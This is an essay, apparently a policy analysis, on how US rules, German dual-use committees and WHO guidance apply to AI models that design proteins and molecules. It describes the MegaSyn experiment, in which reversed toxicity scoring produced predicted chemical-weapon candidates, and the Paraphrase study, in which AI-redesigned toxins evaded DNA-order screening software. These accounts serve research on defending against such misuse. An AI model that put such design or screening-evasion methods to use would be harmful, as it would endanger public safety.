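The government describes the policy as a "single, clear standard". Some scientists who favour tighter rules disagreed, fearing that vague wording would make it harder to know which studies the government will support, according to *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026), a news digest from the Society of Environmental Journalists. CITI Program, which trains research staff in compliance, found that the policy is inconsistent about which institutions need a review entity. One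 part requires a review entity only at institutions whose federally funded research has DGOF potential, and another requires one at every institution with any federal life-science funding. A university that does only computational biology would need a review entity under the second requirement but probably not under the first.

### Why a foreign partner changes the answer

The rules on research abroad depend on who does the work and where. The ban on entities of concern applies to "life sciences research" in general, even if the project involves no biological agent and isn't dangerous. This is why the exemption for computational work doesn't extend to the ban.

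An American university may use a federal grant to design new forms of biological agents on its own computers, but not to have a laboratory in a country of concern build a model of wheat growth. The rule makes more sense as a way to keep federal money and expertise away from rivals than as a measure of how dangerous a project is.

The scope of the ban again depends on the word "involves". The policy explains that the ban covers any work done in a country of concern, and any work that a listed institution or individual does elsewhere outside the United States. An American group that downloads a Chinese company's model and runs it at home is therefore not breaking the rule, because the research takes place in the United States. Paying a Beijing institute to train the model would break it, assuming that China is on the government's list. *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*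 (Cobb, 2026) describes the rule more broadly, as a ban on collaborating with such entities on covered research. The two descriptions might lead to different results for a project in which each side works in its own country and they exchange code.

Computational research in other countries may need an assessment too. If a country's oversight is inadequate and the research could reasonably threaten public health or security, the funding agency must assess the threat before paying for it. This category does not require a biological agent either. The exemption for computing only keeps the research from being prohibited and does not clearly remove the assessment. A federally funded model that designs viruses could therefore get more scrutiny in a friendly country with weak laboratory rules than in the United States.

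### Who would judge a model

The independent review body must include people with expertise in fields such as microbiology, clinical medicine, biosafety, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. The policy's list does not include AI or machine learning. Cybersecurity specialists can advise on whether someone might steal a model, but judging what the model can do takes a different skill. The body may add other fields, so it could recruit machine-learning experts without a change to the policy. University review entities must have at least five members with life-science expertise, but no member has to understand AI.

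This problem is limited while purely computational work stays out of independent review. It matters more when a laboratory asks to build something that a model designed. The reviewers would then want to know how often the model's predictions have been right, and the biologists on the panel may struggle to judge the developer's answer.

The policy leaves the larger question of AI to a separate group. OSTP is to convene officials from several agencies to "monitor advancements" where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. The policy names no members, sets no date for a first meeting, and gives the group no power to review or stop a project. Nextgov calls the group a new oversight body that will review how researchers use and develop the technology, which goes beyond the policy's wording. The Congressional Research Service's account of November 16, 2026 reports no meetings or findings.

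OSTP must review the policy at least every four years and consider new risks from emerging technology each time. The group could supply evidence for an earlier revision, but officials would have to act on it. Other federal rules still focus on the laboratory. In August, NIH (2026) released for comment a draft biosafety policy that would apply to biomedical research "in laboratory settings" with known or potential biohazards.

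### The autumn deadlines

The policy gave agencies 90 days to set up the review body and 120 days to issue guidance to institutions. Officials also had 120 days to draw up the lists of entities of concern. Counting from July 20, the deadlines were October 18 and November 17, 2026. Cobb counted from the policy's release on July 28, which would make each deadline eight days later.

Both deadlines had passed by early December, whichever way they are counted, and the government seems not to have publicly announced the review body or the agencies' guidance. Agencies may have done some of the work privately. Officials also have to publish the lists of entities only "as appropriate", so those lists could exist without the public knowing. But institutions can't follow guidance they haven't seen, so it looks as if the government missed at least the November deadline in practice.

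The policy's opening section gives agencies 180 days to produce implementation guidance, but a later section gives them 120 days to issue guidance to institutions, so agencies that miss the earlier deadline have a partial excuse. The longer period ends on January 16, 2027. By that same day, institutions are supposed to have their review entities and training in place, and agencies are supposed to have added the new terms to their research contracts and grants. Some universities may therefore have to appoint a review committee before they receive the standards it should use.

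Projects that have been suspended remain so for now. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) explains that agencies can process projects flagged as potential DGOF research once the guidance and the review body exist. Until then, a flagged proposal to build an AI-designed virus cannot receive federal funding, although designing such viruses can continue.

### Screening orders for DNA

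Laboratories often order synthetic DNA to turn a design into an organism or a toxin. On November 5, 2026, the White House issued the National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening, which deals with those orders. It came out under the same executive order, 15 months after the deadline, according to the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*

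Recipients of federal life-science funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA only from certified suppliers, as well as benchtop synthesizers, which make DNA in the buyer's own laboratory. A certified supplier must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the units of DNA and RNA, using a service that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. It must also verify its customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Benchtop synthesizers must normally run only jobs that a verified screener has authorized. CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* explains that under the 2024 framework, which this policy replaces, the government relied mainly on suppliers to vouch for themselves. The requirements are phased in over 340 days and take full effect in October 2027.

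Biosecurity specialists cautiously welcomed the policy. Drew Endy of Stanford University considered the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese-language account of reporting by *Science*. He was less sure that NIST would get the money to do so much work so quickly. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology thought the policy would make misuse harder but found some of its important terms vague. Gigi Gronvall called screening one tool among many and wanted more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness.

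None of these duties applies to a company simply because it builds a model. The Congressional Research Service concludes that the policy makes suppliers and their customers responsible, and "not necessarily" the developers of biological design tools or the AI models behind them. Screening still partly fills the gap left by the July policy, because a supplier may notice a dangerous sequence when someone tries to buy it, even if nobody has reviewed the model or its designs. But the screener has to recognise the sequence, and NIST has warned that current tools could miss some AI-designed ones.

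The larger gap is in screening orders from private buyers. The policy's stated aim is to encourage screening of all orders, but NTI found nothing in it to enforce this. A supplier with both federally funded and private customers may find it easiest to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private customers has little reason to pay for screening. In June 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, joined an open letter asking Congress to make screening mandatory. NTI wants legislators to combine two bills, S. 3741 and H.R. 10197, to cover every supplier.

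### Developers A, B and C in 2026

Developer A, the university group with a federal grant, has to evaluate its model under the July policy. The group's leader can probably attest that training on viral protein sequences is not DGOF or potential DGOF research, because the work involves no physical agent. With that attestation, the project avoids independent review. If the grant proposal also includes making one of the model's designs, the policy applies in full to that part. If the group had an entity of concern do some of the training abroad, it would lose its federal funding for that work. The synthesis policy affects Developer A only when someone in the group orders DNA or a machine to make it.

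Neither policy requires anything of Developer B, the company that trains a general-purpose model without federal life-science funds. The July policy "strongly" encourages institutions outside the funding system to adopt equivalent oversight if they do research in the four categories. Failing to do so may affect their future eligibility for federal funding and contracting. That possibility would matter to a company that sells software to the government, but it matters little for Developer B because training the model involves no biological agent.

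If Developer B accepted a federal grant or contract for life-science research, it would have to evaluate all its life-science research, including projects it paid for itself, because the policy counts corporations as research institutions. Studies of how well the model helps biologists would probably count as life-science research. It is much less clear whether training the whole model would, and the policy has no rule for a product in which biology is one subject among thousands.

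Developer C pays a laboratory to make and test the model's designs. If the laboratory receives federal life-science money, it must evaluate the experiment and report any DGOF or potential DGOF research to its main funding agency once a year. But the independent review body would not review this experiment, because it reviews only projects that agencies are considering for federal funding. The policy "strongly" encourages the laboratory to have procedures for stopping DGOF research. CITI Program reads these provisions as duties to oversee and report, not as a ban on privately funded work, so the laboratory could apparently report a very dangerous experiment and continue it.

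The drafters noted that closing this gap needs new legislation, and an interagency working group is to explore laws and regulations for research that includes privately funded work. If Developer C chose a laboratory with no federal money, even the evaluation and the annual report would be voluntary, as would buying DNA from a certified supplier. The Federal Select Agent Program would still apply, with legal penalties, but it covers only certain agents and toxins, which may not include a newly designed organism.

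## Germany's review of security-relevant research in every field

In Germany, researchers in any field can take a project to a dual-use committee, including computer scientists, engineers and psychologists as well as virologists. The committees ask whether someone could misuse the results to do harm, while American dual-use reviewers look for life-science research and usually for a biological agent. The German committees' advice is normally not binding, and they serve universities and research institutes, not technology companies.

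### Two levels of concern

The dispute over the H5N1 bird flu studies helped bring about the German system too. The German Research Foundation (DFG), which funds academic research in all fields, leads it with the Leopoldina, the national academy of sciences. *Scientific Freedom and Scientific Responsibility* (DFG and Leopoldina, 2014) argued that laws could cover the risk of misuse only to a limited extent. *Scientific Freedom and Security Interests in Times of Geopolitical Polarisation* (Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, 2024) explains that this is because research methods keep changing and scientists can rarely predict how others will apply their results. The DFG and Leopoldina's recommendations, revised in 2022, therefore ask researchers to weigh the risks themselves and institutions to set up committees to advise them.

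The current definitions are in DFG and Leopoldina's *Leitfaden für die Arbeit der Kommissionen für Ethik sicherheitsrelevanter Forschung*, a 2026 guide for ethics committees on security-relevant research. It defines such research as scientific work that may produce knowledge, products or technologies that someone could misuse to harm human dignity, life, health, freedom, property, the environment or peaceful coexistence. The research is "of concern" when the misuse could follow directly and the harm could be considerable.

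Misuse is direct when it requires no substantial further steps. Committees judge this by the skills, expertise, equipment and other resources a misuser would need, and by how long the misuse would take. The laboratory work needed to make a dangerous design therefore clearly counts in this judgment, whereas the 2024 US policy left open whether it does.

Under the German test, an AI model that finds flaws in Wi-Fi routers could be more worrying than one that designs viral proteins, if the damage is large enough. The protein model is security-relevant, but it may not be "of concern" while its user still needs a good laboratory and months of skilled work. The router model may need only a laptop and a user who wants to break into routers. These assessments can change as general-purpose models supply more of the missing expertise.

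### How a review works

DFG and Leopoldina publish model statutes that each institution can adapt. Under the version of December 5, 2025, a review goes as follows:

1. A researcher should apply before starting a potentially security-relevant project, or when a risk becomes apparent during the work. The committee can also open a case itself after a tip. Members of the institution must then answer truthfully and provide the relevant documents.
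2. The chair makes a first assessment within about two weeks. If the project is not security-relevant or its risks are insignificant, the committee can clear it by a unanimous vote.
3. Otherwise the committee holds a formal review, which should take no more than four weeks. It can consult outside experts, and the researchers can respond and submit expert reports of their own.
4. The committee clears the project, clears it with conditions or advises against it. It sends its decision to the researchers and to the institution's leadership.
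5. If a serious or unexpected risk appears later, the committee must hear of it at once and can withdraw or change its decision.

The committee considers what the researchers and their funders want to achieve, how likely the results are to spread, how much harm misuse could do, and whether countermeasures exist. It also considers the harm of not doing the research, such as failing to develop a vaccine.

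The guide says a committee must ask whether a project adds to the risk or whether comparable information is already public, which is particularly hard to answer for AI. The developer of a chatbot trained on published papers could argue that the chatbot adds no risk. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert report that experts often make a similar point about known toxins and pathogens, but that the main worries about AI are easier access to such knowledge and new agents that defenders could not recognise. On that view, a model can add to the risk even if it contains no new information.

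The conditions a committee can attach were mostly written for ordinary research projects, but several suit models. The committee can ask for a different method, a usage agreement, encrypted data, or publication that is delayed, shortened or limited to certain people. For a developer, this could mean leaving some data out of training or giving approved users access to a model without releasing its weights. Timing matters more for models than for most projects because nobody can reliably recall weights that strangers have downloaded, even if the committee later withdraws its approval.

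### How much the advice binds

Under the model statutes, the committee's decision is an aid to the researcher's own ethical judgment and is not binding. A scientist can legally go ahead after a negative decision unless some other rule prevents it.

Other rules sometimes require researchers to consult their local ethics committee. At Forschungszentrum Jülich, a large research centre, researchers with security-relevant projects must consult the committee, and offices such as the one that handles outside funding check that they have. The executive board then makes the final decision. The DFG asks applicants who see a direct risk of seriously harmful misuse to explain the risks, the benefits and any precautions. They must attach the committee's statement if their university's rules require its involvement. In some calls for international projects on the bioeconomy and quantum technology, the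 federal research ministry has required applicants to involve their local committee, if they have one, before applying. Publishers increasingly ask for ethics decisions as well, according to the DFG and Leopoldina.

So the advice has the most force when an employer or funder chooses to act on it. The United States similarly relies on grant conditions, but German funders can attach theirs to a project in any field.

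### What the committees have reviewed

At the end of 2025, DFG and Leopoldina knew of more than 120 committees or similar bodies, which together advised over 300 research institutions. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert had counted at least 122 committees in September 2024 and thought growth was levelling off.

The committees handle few cases. Four surveys found at least 124 between 2016 and 2023, and committees advised outright against nine. For 2022 and 2023, 11 committees reported at least 30 projects. Seven were in biology, six in engineering and two in computer science, and the committees gave no field for the other 15. They cleared at least seven projects without conditions and 11 with conditions, and advised entirely against two. The true totals are probably higher, because only about half of the contact persons replied to the latest survey. The figures also predate much of the recent progress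 in AI. DFG's *Wissenschaftliche Selbstregulierung und Sicherheitsverantwortung* (2026) announces a newer report.

Both completely negative decisions concerned the people involved more than the technology. One committee judged an energy project to be an arms collaboration, and another objected to Chinese partners known to work with China's military. The conditions committees set for biology projects were closer to those of traditional dual-use review. One committee wanted to see risky results from experiments on potentially pandemic pathogens before the researchers published them.

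The committees review AI projects. The University of Lübeck's committee advised on software that analyses images from helicopters to find people in distress and could also be used for harmful purposes. A committee at the Technical University of Applied Sciences in Wildau considered the use of AI on patients' genetic data. Fifteen Bavarian universities share a committee that has received more and more projects on AI and automated driving. The University of Hamburg's computer science department has its own ethics form, with questions about misuse and military use.

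None of the real AI cases that Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert describe involved a model that designs proteins or pathogens, so there is little evidence of how a committee would handle one. Some members of the national Joint Committee ran a simulated review of a study in which researchers used drug-discovery software to predict toxic molecules. The exercise tested whether the guiding questions could work for such a study, but it could not test whether a researcher would have asked for a review.

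### What broad coverage costs

The German definition covers research that American dual-use policy would not. Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert give two examples that involve no pathogen but could plausibly lead to serious harm: a study of how young people become radicalised online, which might help terrorist recruiters, and an algorithm that predicts sexual orientation from portrait photos, which might help a government that punishes homosexuality.

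A definition this broad has a vague boundary. Almost any useful result could help someone do harm, and the first level of the definition requires only that possibility. The 2016 model statutes called for researchers to seek advice when a project carried "significant" risks, but under the 2025 version they are to apply whenever a project is potentially security-relevant. Taken literally, this could include a large share of a computer science department's work.

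DFG and Leopoldina refuse to set universal criteria or "red lines" because they think each case depends on its circumstances. They expect committees to concentrate on the much smaller group of projects where misuse would be direct and the harm considerable. That is a fair reply to the worry about overload, and the quick preliminary assessment also helps. Judging case by case is less helpful to a developer who wants to know in advance what a committee will decide. Precise lists have not given American institutions much certainty either, as complaints at the workshop run by Gillum and colleagues showed. But Germany has particular difficulty building up precedents, because committee members must keep cases confidential and the field of research was not published for half of the recent cases in the survey.

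The committees' expertise in AI is also uneven. The national Joint Committee includes Ulrike von Luxburg, who works on the theory of machine learning, according to Leopoldina's *Joint Committee on the Handling of Security-Relevant Research*. But it mainly supports the local committees, which review the projects. The model statutes suggest at least five members from different disciplines, including a lawyer and someone from ethics, philosophy or theology, but they do not call for a computer scientist. A committee can consult one, which is easy at a technical university but harder at a small college. Shared committees like the Bavarian one partly solve this problem.

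Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert, who work for the Joint Committee's office, openly describe other weaknesses. Committee members are often overstretched because they also teach and do research, and committees lose experience when responsibilities change. On average, contact persons rated their committee's visibility within the institution below 50 on a scale of 0 to 100. Low visibility is a serious flaw in a system that relies on researchers to come forward, and it makes the nine negative decisions hard to interpret. Dangerous projects may be rare in universities, as the Joint Committee believes, or some may never reach a committee.

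Defenders of the system object to stricter enforcement. Gerald Haug of the Leopoldina and Katja Becker of the DFG warn in their preface to the 2024 report that trying to eliminate every risk could paralyse research with paperwork. They want responsibility to stay with individual scientists, whose freedom the German constitution protects. Their argument is persuasive for most of the projects that committees see, where an early conversation may be enough to fix a problem. It is weaker for the rare researcher who disagrees with the committee and can release something that can't be recalled.

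### The World Health Organization's framework

The World Health Organization (WHO) published its *Global guidance framework for the responsible use of the life sciences* in September 2022. The framework is narrower than the German recommendations because it is about the life sciences. But the WHO recognised that biology was converging with other fields, including AI, and addressed its advice to funders, publishers and companies as well as governments and laboratories.

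The framework therefore covers researchers who build biological design models. It is less clear whether it covers developers of general-purpose models, and the WHO did not set out a separate procedure for reviewing trained models. The framework came out about two months before ChatGPT. It is voluntary, so it places no legal duty on either group.

### Developers A, B and C in Germany

Developer A, the university group that trains a model on viral proteins, should apply to its local committee if the university has adopted the model statutes. The committee can review the project without deciding whether a file of model weights is a biological agent. It would probably find the project security-relevant and then argue about how directly someone could misuse the model. It might clear the training but advise against posting the weights. The group could ignore that advice, though it might then have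 trouble with its university or a funder.

Developer B, the company with a general-purpose model, shows the limits of field-neutral review. Its model easily meets the first level of the definition and might meet the second. But the company does not have to set up a committee, and a university's committee has no authority over it. The recommendations are written for scientists and research institutions, and the only industry association that had named a contact person by September 2024 represents biotechnology. If Developer B trained part of the model with a German university, the university's researchers should take their share of the project to their own committee. Export controls could also apply to some software and technical help that the company provides abroad, regardless of any committee's opinion.

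If Developer C pays a university laboratory to test its designs, the laboratory's researchers should ask for a review, and the committee can ask about the company's aims and what the model might produce next. The committee's conditions would affect the laboratory's part of the work, but the company could continue training the model. A private laboratory may have no committee, but it would still have to follow Germany's laws on genetic engineering and dangerous biological substances, which, as Fritsch and Krätzner-Ebert point out, apply to private research too.

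## MegaSyn and the Paraphrase Project, two studies of how design models could be misused

In its simulated review, Germany's Joint Committee considered a study that used drug-discovery software to predict toxic molecules. The best-known study of this kind came from Collaborations Pharmaceuticals, a small company in Raleigh, North Carolina, and nobody formally weighed its risks before the company's scientists ran it. Two years later, Microsoft researchers studied a similar risk with proteins. Both teams worked only on computers and deliberately looked for ways to misuse design software. Each then had to decide how much to publish, and no dual-use policy required anyone to review that decision.

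### A drug-discovery model with its aim reversed

In 2021 the Spiez Laboratory, a Swiss government institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, invited the company to give a conference talk on how someone could misuse drug-discovery AI. The company's MegaSyn model proposes new molecules as possible medicines. It normally scores a molecule higher if it seems likely to act on a disease target and lower if it looks toxic. For the talk, the scientists reversed the toxicity rule so that toxic molecules scored higher.

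Sean Ekins, the company's chief executive, writes in *Dual Use of Artificial Intelligence-powered Drug Discovery* that the model took under six hours to generate about 40,000 molecules that met the team's threshold. Some were known chemical warfare agents, although the training data had not included them. Many others were new, and the software predicted that they would be more toxic than the known agents.

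The scientists did not make any of the molecules, test them on cells or animals, or check whether a chemist could produce them. The 40,000 figure therefore counts proposed molecules that passed a computer's test. The best evidence that the model's predictions had some validity is that it found some molecules chemists already know to be lethal, but this is little help in estimating how many of the new ones would be lethal.

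In a response the following month, *A different shade of grey*, von Csefalvay (2022) called AI-designed chemical weapons an "unreasonable spectre" and remarked that the world already has enough chemical warfare agents. This is a good objection to the most dramatic reading of the study, because an attacker doesn't need a new poison and would still have to make and spread whichever one they chose. It is less relevant to the conference organisers' question of where the technology was heading.

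### Why the company had not seen the danger

The company's scientists had spent decades using computers to improve health, and their models predicted toxicity so that drug designers could avoid it. They were vaguely aware of concerns about laboratories with pathogens or toxic chemicals, but thought these did not apply to them because they worked "in a virtual setting". They wrote that they were "not trained to consider" misuse, and even their own projects on Ebola and neurotoxins had not made them think about it.

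Evans (2022), in *When All Research Is Dual Use*, used the case to argue that better training alone won't solve the problem, because whether anyone asks if a tool could do harm depends as much on institutional culture, money and politics as on the science. The MegaSyn case fits this argument, since the scientists already had the relevant knowledge but asked the question only after a foreign government laboratory invited them to. A company with an equally capable model could fail to ask it without such an invitation.

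Ekins later told the National Academies workshop on computational biology that the work had lacked oversight. "I own my own company, so I am the oversight," he said. He had no training in dual-use issues, had not assessed the benefits and risks, and had no plan for reducing the risks.

Some review did take place before publication. Staff at Spiez read and approved the manuscript before the team submitted it to *Nature Machine Intelligence*. The team left details of its method out of the article but showed them to the journal's reviewers, and the editor and reviewers then removed more. Ekins recounts that after five months of review, the journal accidentally released the article before telling the team.

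The article brought Ekins calls from the White House and the FBI, and invitations from arms-control bodies. The team briefed the White House science office. In Scientific American's *AI Drug Discovery Systems Might Be Repurposed to Make Chemical Weapons*, co-author Filippa Lentzos of King's College London said she hoped the work could be "a useful springboard for policy development". The team's article also drew requests for help designing chemical weapons, which Ekins refused. He told the National Academies workshop that he would probably not have published the work if he had foreseen the consequences.

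A reviewer who saw the plan at the start might have suggested briefing governments privately first. That could have given officials much of the same warning without publicizing the idea, though it would have reached far fewer drug-discovery companies. Ekins now wants oversight of computational research that could lead to dual-use models, and a benefit-risk assessment before such work begins. He also recommends ethics training for computing students and limits on who can use a model. But he worries that restrictions on AI could become part of a broader attack on science.

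### A chemical study under rules for biology

Lack of federal funding, the usual reason American dual-use policy does not cover a company, was not the reason here. *A teachable moment for dual-use* (Urbina, Lentzos and colleagues, 2022), the team's follow-up letter, lists a small-business grant from NIH. Predicting how molecules affect the body is also arguably life-science research, since the policies in force at the time defined the life sciences very broadly.

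The study fell outside those policies because it involved no listed agent. The list did include toxins, but a toxin here means a poison that comes from a living thing, so a synthetic nerve agent does not qualify, however deadly it is. The July 2026 policy keeps this limit, because its definition of a biological agent includes toxins only if they are biologically derived. The gap is therefore wider for chemistry than for biology. Dual-use review may apply once a laboratory builds an AI-designed virus, but it would not apply to a laboratory that made one of MegaSyn's molecules.

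Other laws would apply to that laboratory, above all the Chemical Weapons Convention. Almost every country has joined this treaty, which came into force in 1997. It bans developing, producing, acquiring, stockpiling, transferring and using chemical weapons, and helping anyone else do these things. It binds governments, which must make the same acts crimes for people under their jurisdiction.

The treaty defines chemical weapons by purpose. Any toxic chemical counts as one unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as medicine, industry, research or protection against chemical weapons, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The definition applies equally to known chemicals and new molecules proposed by a model. In this respect the treaty is broader than the American lists of biological agents.

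The treaty, however, places very few obligations on someone who only does computational work. Its declarations and inspections cover physical chemicals and the plants that make or use them, not files of molecular structures. It does not require a developer to register a model, assess its risks before training it, or tell an inspector what the model has generated.

The designer's purpose can change this. The treaty does not define "developing" a weapon, and the term may already cover someone who designs a molecule to build one. Knowingly designing a molecule for somebody else's weapon could count as assistance, which American law also makes a crime. If Ekins had helped the people who contacted him, he could have faced prosecution. His team ran its experiment to warn others, which is almost certainly a permitted purpose. Prosecutors can therefore use the treaty against a malicious designer,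 but it hardly affects a developer who is careless or has never considered misuse.

### Redesigned proteins and the software that screens DNA orders

The Microsoft study began in 2023, when the company's chief scientific officer, Eric Horvitz, wanted a concrete case for a workshop on AI and biosecurity. According to Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat*, he asked whether current AI tools could redesign toxic proteins so that they kept their structure, and possibly their function, while evading the software that checks DNA orders. If so, he also wanted to know whether researchers could quietly work with the affected companies to improve that software.

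DNA suppliers used this software voluntarily long before the federal screening policy of November 2026. It mainly looks for sequences similar to known dangerous ones. Horvitz and his colleague Bruce Wittmann started with thousands of redesigned versions of one well-known toxin. Nearly all of them got past the software of two major suppliers, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies, according to a Microsoft Research podcast.

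The team then extended the test to 72 proteins: 62 toxins and 10 viral proteins. Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* reports roughly 76,000 redesigned versions. *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science* in October 2025, gives the full results. It concludes that existing tools could not reliably detect redesigned sequences and that software updates greatly improved detection.

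The software recognised nearly all the original proteins but did much worse with the redesigned versions. eWeek's *‘Up to 100%’ of AI-Crafted Toxins Escape DNA Screens* reports that one product flagged only about 23% of the redesigned versions, and that the average detection rate was 72% after most vendors updated their software. Science News reports that the updated software missed about 3%. Most likely, the 72% detection rate covers all the redesigned versions, while the 3% miss rate covers only those that computer predictions rated most likely to work. The 3% figure matters more for safety, because a toxin that doesn't work is harmless even if a supplier ships it.

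But a computer also decided which designs belonged in that group, and the researchers made none of the proteins. Natalio Krasnogor, a professor of computing science and synthetic biology at Newcastle University, took the risk seriously but pointed out that the study had not considered whether anyone could build the designs. He added, in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study on strengthening biosecurity screening for genes*, that turning a sequence into a useful amount of working toxin takes expertise, equipment, time and money.

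A later laboratory study supports his caution. In *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies*, Ikonomova, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) tested versions of harmless proteins redesigned with AI tools. The tools could produce proteins with the right predicted structure, but these did not necessarily stay active. The researchers concluded that AI systems could not yet reliably rewrite a protein so that it both stayed active and evaded screening.

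This makes the original vulnerability look less severe than it did from the headline numbers. It also makes the 3% figure less certain, because predicted structure is evidently an imperfect guide to which designs are dangerous. The result will become outdated, too. James Diggans of Twist Bioscience, who worked on both studies, said in October 2025 that the Paraphrase Project's design tools were already two years old, and he wanted someone to repeat the exercise every six months. Tessa Alexanian, another co-author, expects screening to get harder as AI tools design proteins that are less and less like natural ones.

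### Fixing the software before publishing

Horvitz showed the first report to a few trusted people, including officials. Greg McKelvey, then the biosecurity lead at the National Security Council, brought a copy to the workshop and advised against distributing it, according to The Tech (2025), a student newspaper at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology.

The team then followed a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers who find a serious software flaw often tell the maker in confidence and publish only after a fix is available. Horvitz's group assembled screening specialists, suppliers and biosecurity organisations and worked with them privately for ten months. Around July 2024, it told the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, an association of more than 40 companies and organisations, about the problem and the updated software at the same time. The group posted a preprint in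 December 2024.

Wittmann recalled that the main screening platforms had a fix for the first toxin within a week or two, and that the team had expanded its paper within about two months. The team then spent a year and a half to nearly two years deciding what to publish and how.

This went better than the H5N1 affair, because the people who could reduce the danger heard about it first. But the method works only when someone can fix the problem, as the owner of flawed screening software can. The MegaSyn team had found a capability, and no update can stop toxicity predictions from being useful to a poisoner. The Microsoft team also had unusual advantages. Horvitz knew White House officials through his policy work, and Microsoft could afford to have staff work on publication questions for many months. A university group that found a similar problem might not know whom to contact.

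### Access by application

Some experts advised the Paraphrase team to publish everything so that other researchers could reproduce the work and build better defences, while others thought that such information should never become public. The team submitted a paper without the most sensitive details, but the peer reviewers at *Science* then asked for some of them.

The solution was to let readers apply for access, as Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes. Researchers give their identity, affiliation and intended use to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, and a committee of biosecurity experts reviews each request. Successful applicants sign an agreement, which may require confidentiality, before they receive anything. IBBIS can release material more widely if the danger fades, and another trusted organisation would take over if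 IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to run the programme permanently.

Alexanian, who works at IBBIS, explained in the Microsoft Research podcast how the authors decided what to publish. They asked whether publishing each item would make harm easier, given what was already public. For much of the material they decided it would not, and the *Science* paper contains a good deal that the preprint left out. They put the rest into three tiers. The lowest contains the redesigned sequences, the next adds the screening results for each one, and the highest contains the software. IBBIS plans to approve most applicants for access who have a recognisable institution and a sensible reason, and to tell the others why it refused them so that they can reply.

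Microsoft believes *Science* was the first leading journal to formally endorse tiered access for hazardous information, and Horvitz hopes other fields will copy the approach. It addresses a problem from the H5N1 debate, in which the advisory board wanted to withhold details from general readers but had no working system for giving them to legitimate scientists.

Others can copy this tiered access only to a limited extent. At the National Academies workshop, Jim Brase of Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory argued that tiers are hard to apply to a biological design system, because a person either has access to it or does not. Once anyone has a copy, he added, "it's out of your control". A confidentiality agreement discourages a recipient from passing on a file but can't physically prevent it. Jamie Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative told the same workshop that independent academics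 and small start-ups cannot afford to build tiered-access systems, and wanted governments to help pay for them.

### Who should review a computational paper

The National Academies held this workshop on April 3 and 4, 2025, with funding from the National Science Foundation. It had 250 participants. The proceedings record the views of individuals and make no joint recommendation, so they are better evidence of where specialists disagree than of what they would accept.

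Diggans told the National Academies workshop that the experts who reviewed the Paraphrase report had widely differing opinions, which seemed to reflect each person's own tolerance for risk. The most cautious reviewers had the most influence, because the authors tended to keep removing information until everyone was satisfied. Nobody could settle the disagreements by experiment without making the proteins and testing whether they were good weapons. Diggans wanted a shared vocabulary and more formal norms for deciding what counts as hazardous information.

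Nick Sofroniew of EvolutionaryScale, which builds protein models, had a different experience. The company asked its outside experts to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks instead of hypothetical ones, and they agreed fairly easily on whether to release a model. Clear instructions may produce agreement, but these may also have excluded the questions on which the experts would have disagreed.

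Anthony Gitter of the University of Wisconsin–Madison thought that scientists should share by default and control access only for very specific reasons, because open sharing had helped biological AI advance so quickly. Kenneth Oye of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology said at the National Academies workshop that editors and biosafety officers need access to sensitive knowledge to judge it, so restricting it can make them less able to do their jobs. Steinn Sigurðsson, who spoke for a large preprint server for physics and computer science, thought restrictions usually delay the spread of information without preventing it. He warned that taking down a paper can draw attention to it.

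The case for restraint starts from the fact that researchers can release a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. Michael Imperiale of the University of Michigan, an original member of the government's biosecurity advisory board, told the National Academies workshop that openness deserved a fresh look because dangerous work now costs less and many more people can do it than decades ago. He also pointed out that scientists already accept controlled access to data about human subjects.

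The argument from permanence seems stronger for the few results that could directly help an attacker, because a delay of several months does little harm compared with an irreversible mistake. It supports starting with limited access and widening it, as the Paraphrase team did between their preprint and the *Science* paper. For most computational biology, the delay would bring little benefit. Widening access gradually is compatible even with Sigurðsson's objection, since ten months was long enough for suppliers to update their software.

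Participants found it harder to agree on who should make these decisions. Journals are the obvious candidates and have some experience. After the H5N1 dispute, the American Society for Microbiology set up a committee to examine worrying papers. It has asked authors for changes but has never rejected a paper on safety or security grounds. Imperiale, who described the committee, nonetheless thought publication was "way too late in the process" to stop anything. Authors can try another journal, and those in AI can also skip journals altogether. Gitter said many AI developers post their models and results online. Sigurðsson's server receives about 20,000 papers a month and releases them without peer review.

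Funders could act earlier, but Girish Patangay thought they understood the risks less well than the people doing the work. His organization, the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative, funds and builds biological models. Researchers know their models best, but Imperiale found them optimistic about their own work and often unaware of the dangers. He himself had not heard of the Biological Weapons Convention until he joined the advisory board. Jennifer Gibson of the data repository Dryad did not think researchers should be responsible for designing and running a tiered-access system.

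Brase said that Lawrence Livermore was extending its existing dual-use reviews to computational research. This is close to reclassification in practice, though no policy required it. But he admitted that the laboratory lacked the tools and policies to make consistent decisions about releasing models and data.

Several participants favoured approving most projects quickly and reviewing a few more closely. Researchers would answer simple questions, such as whether a model could make a pathogen more virulent, and a "yes" would lead to a fuller review. Some participants also wanted a government advisory group for difficult cases. They left open whether computational biology needs a governing body or should rely on personal responsibility.

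### Investigating misuse and building a model

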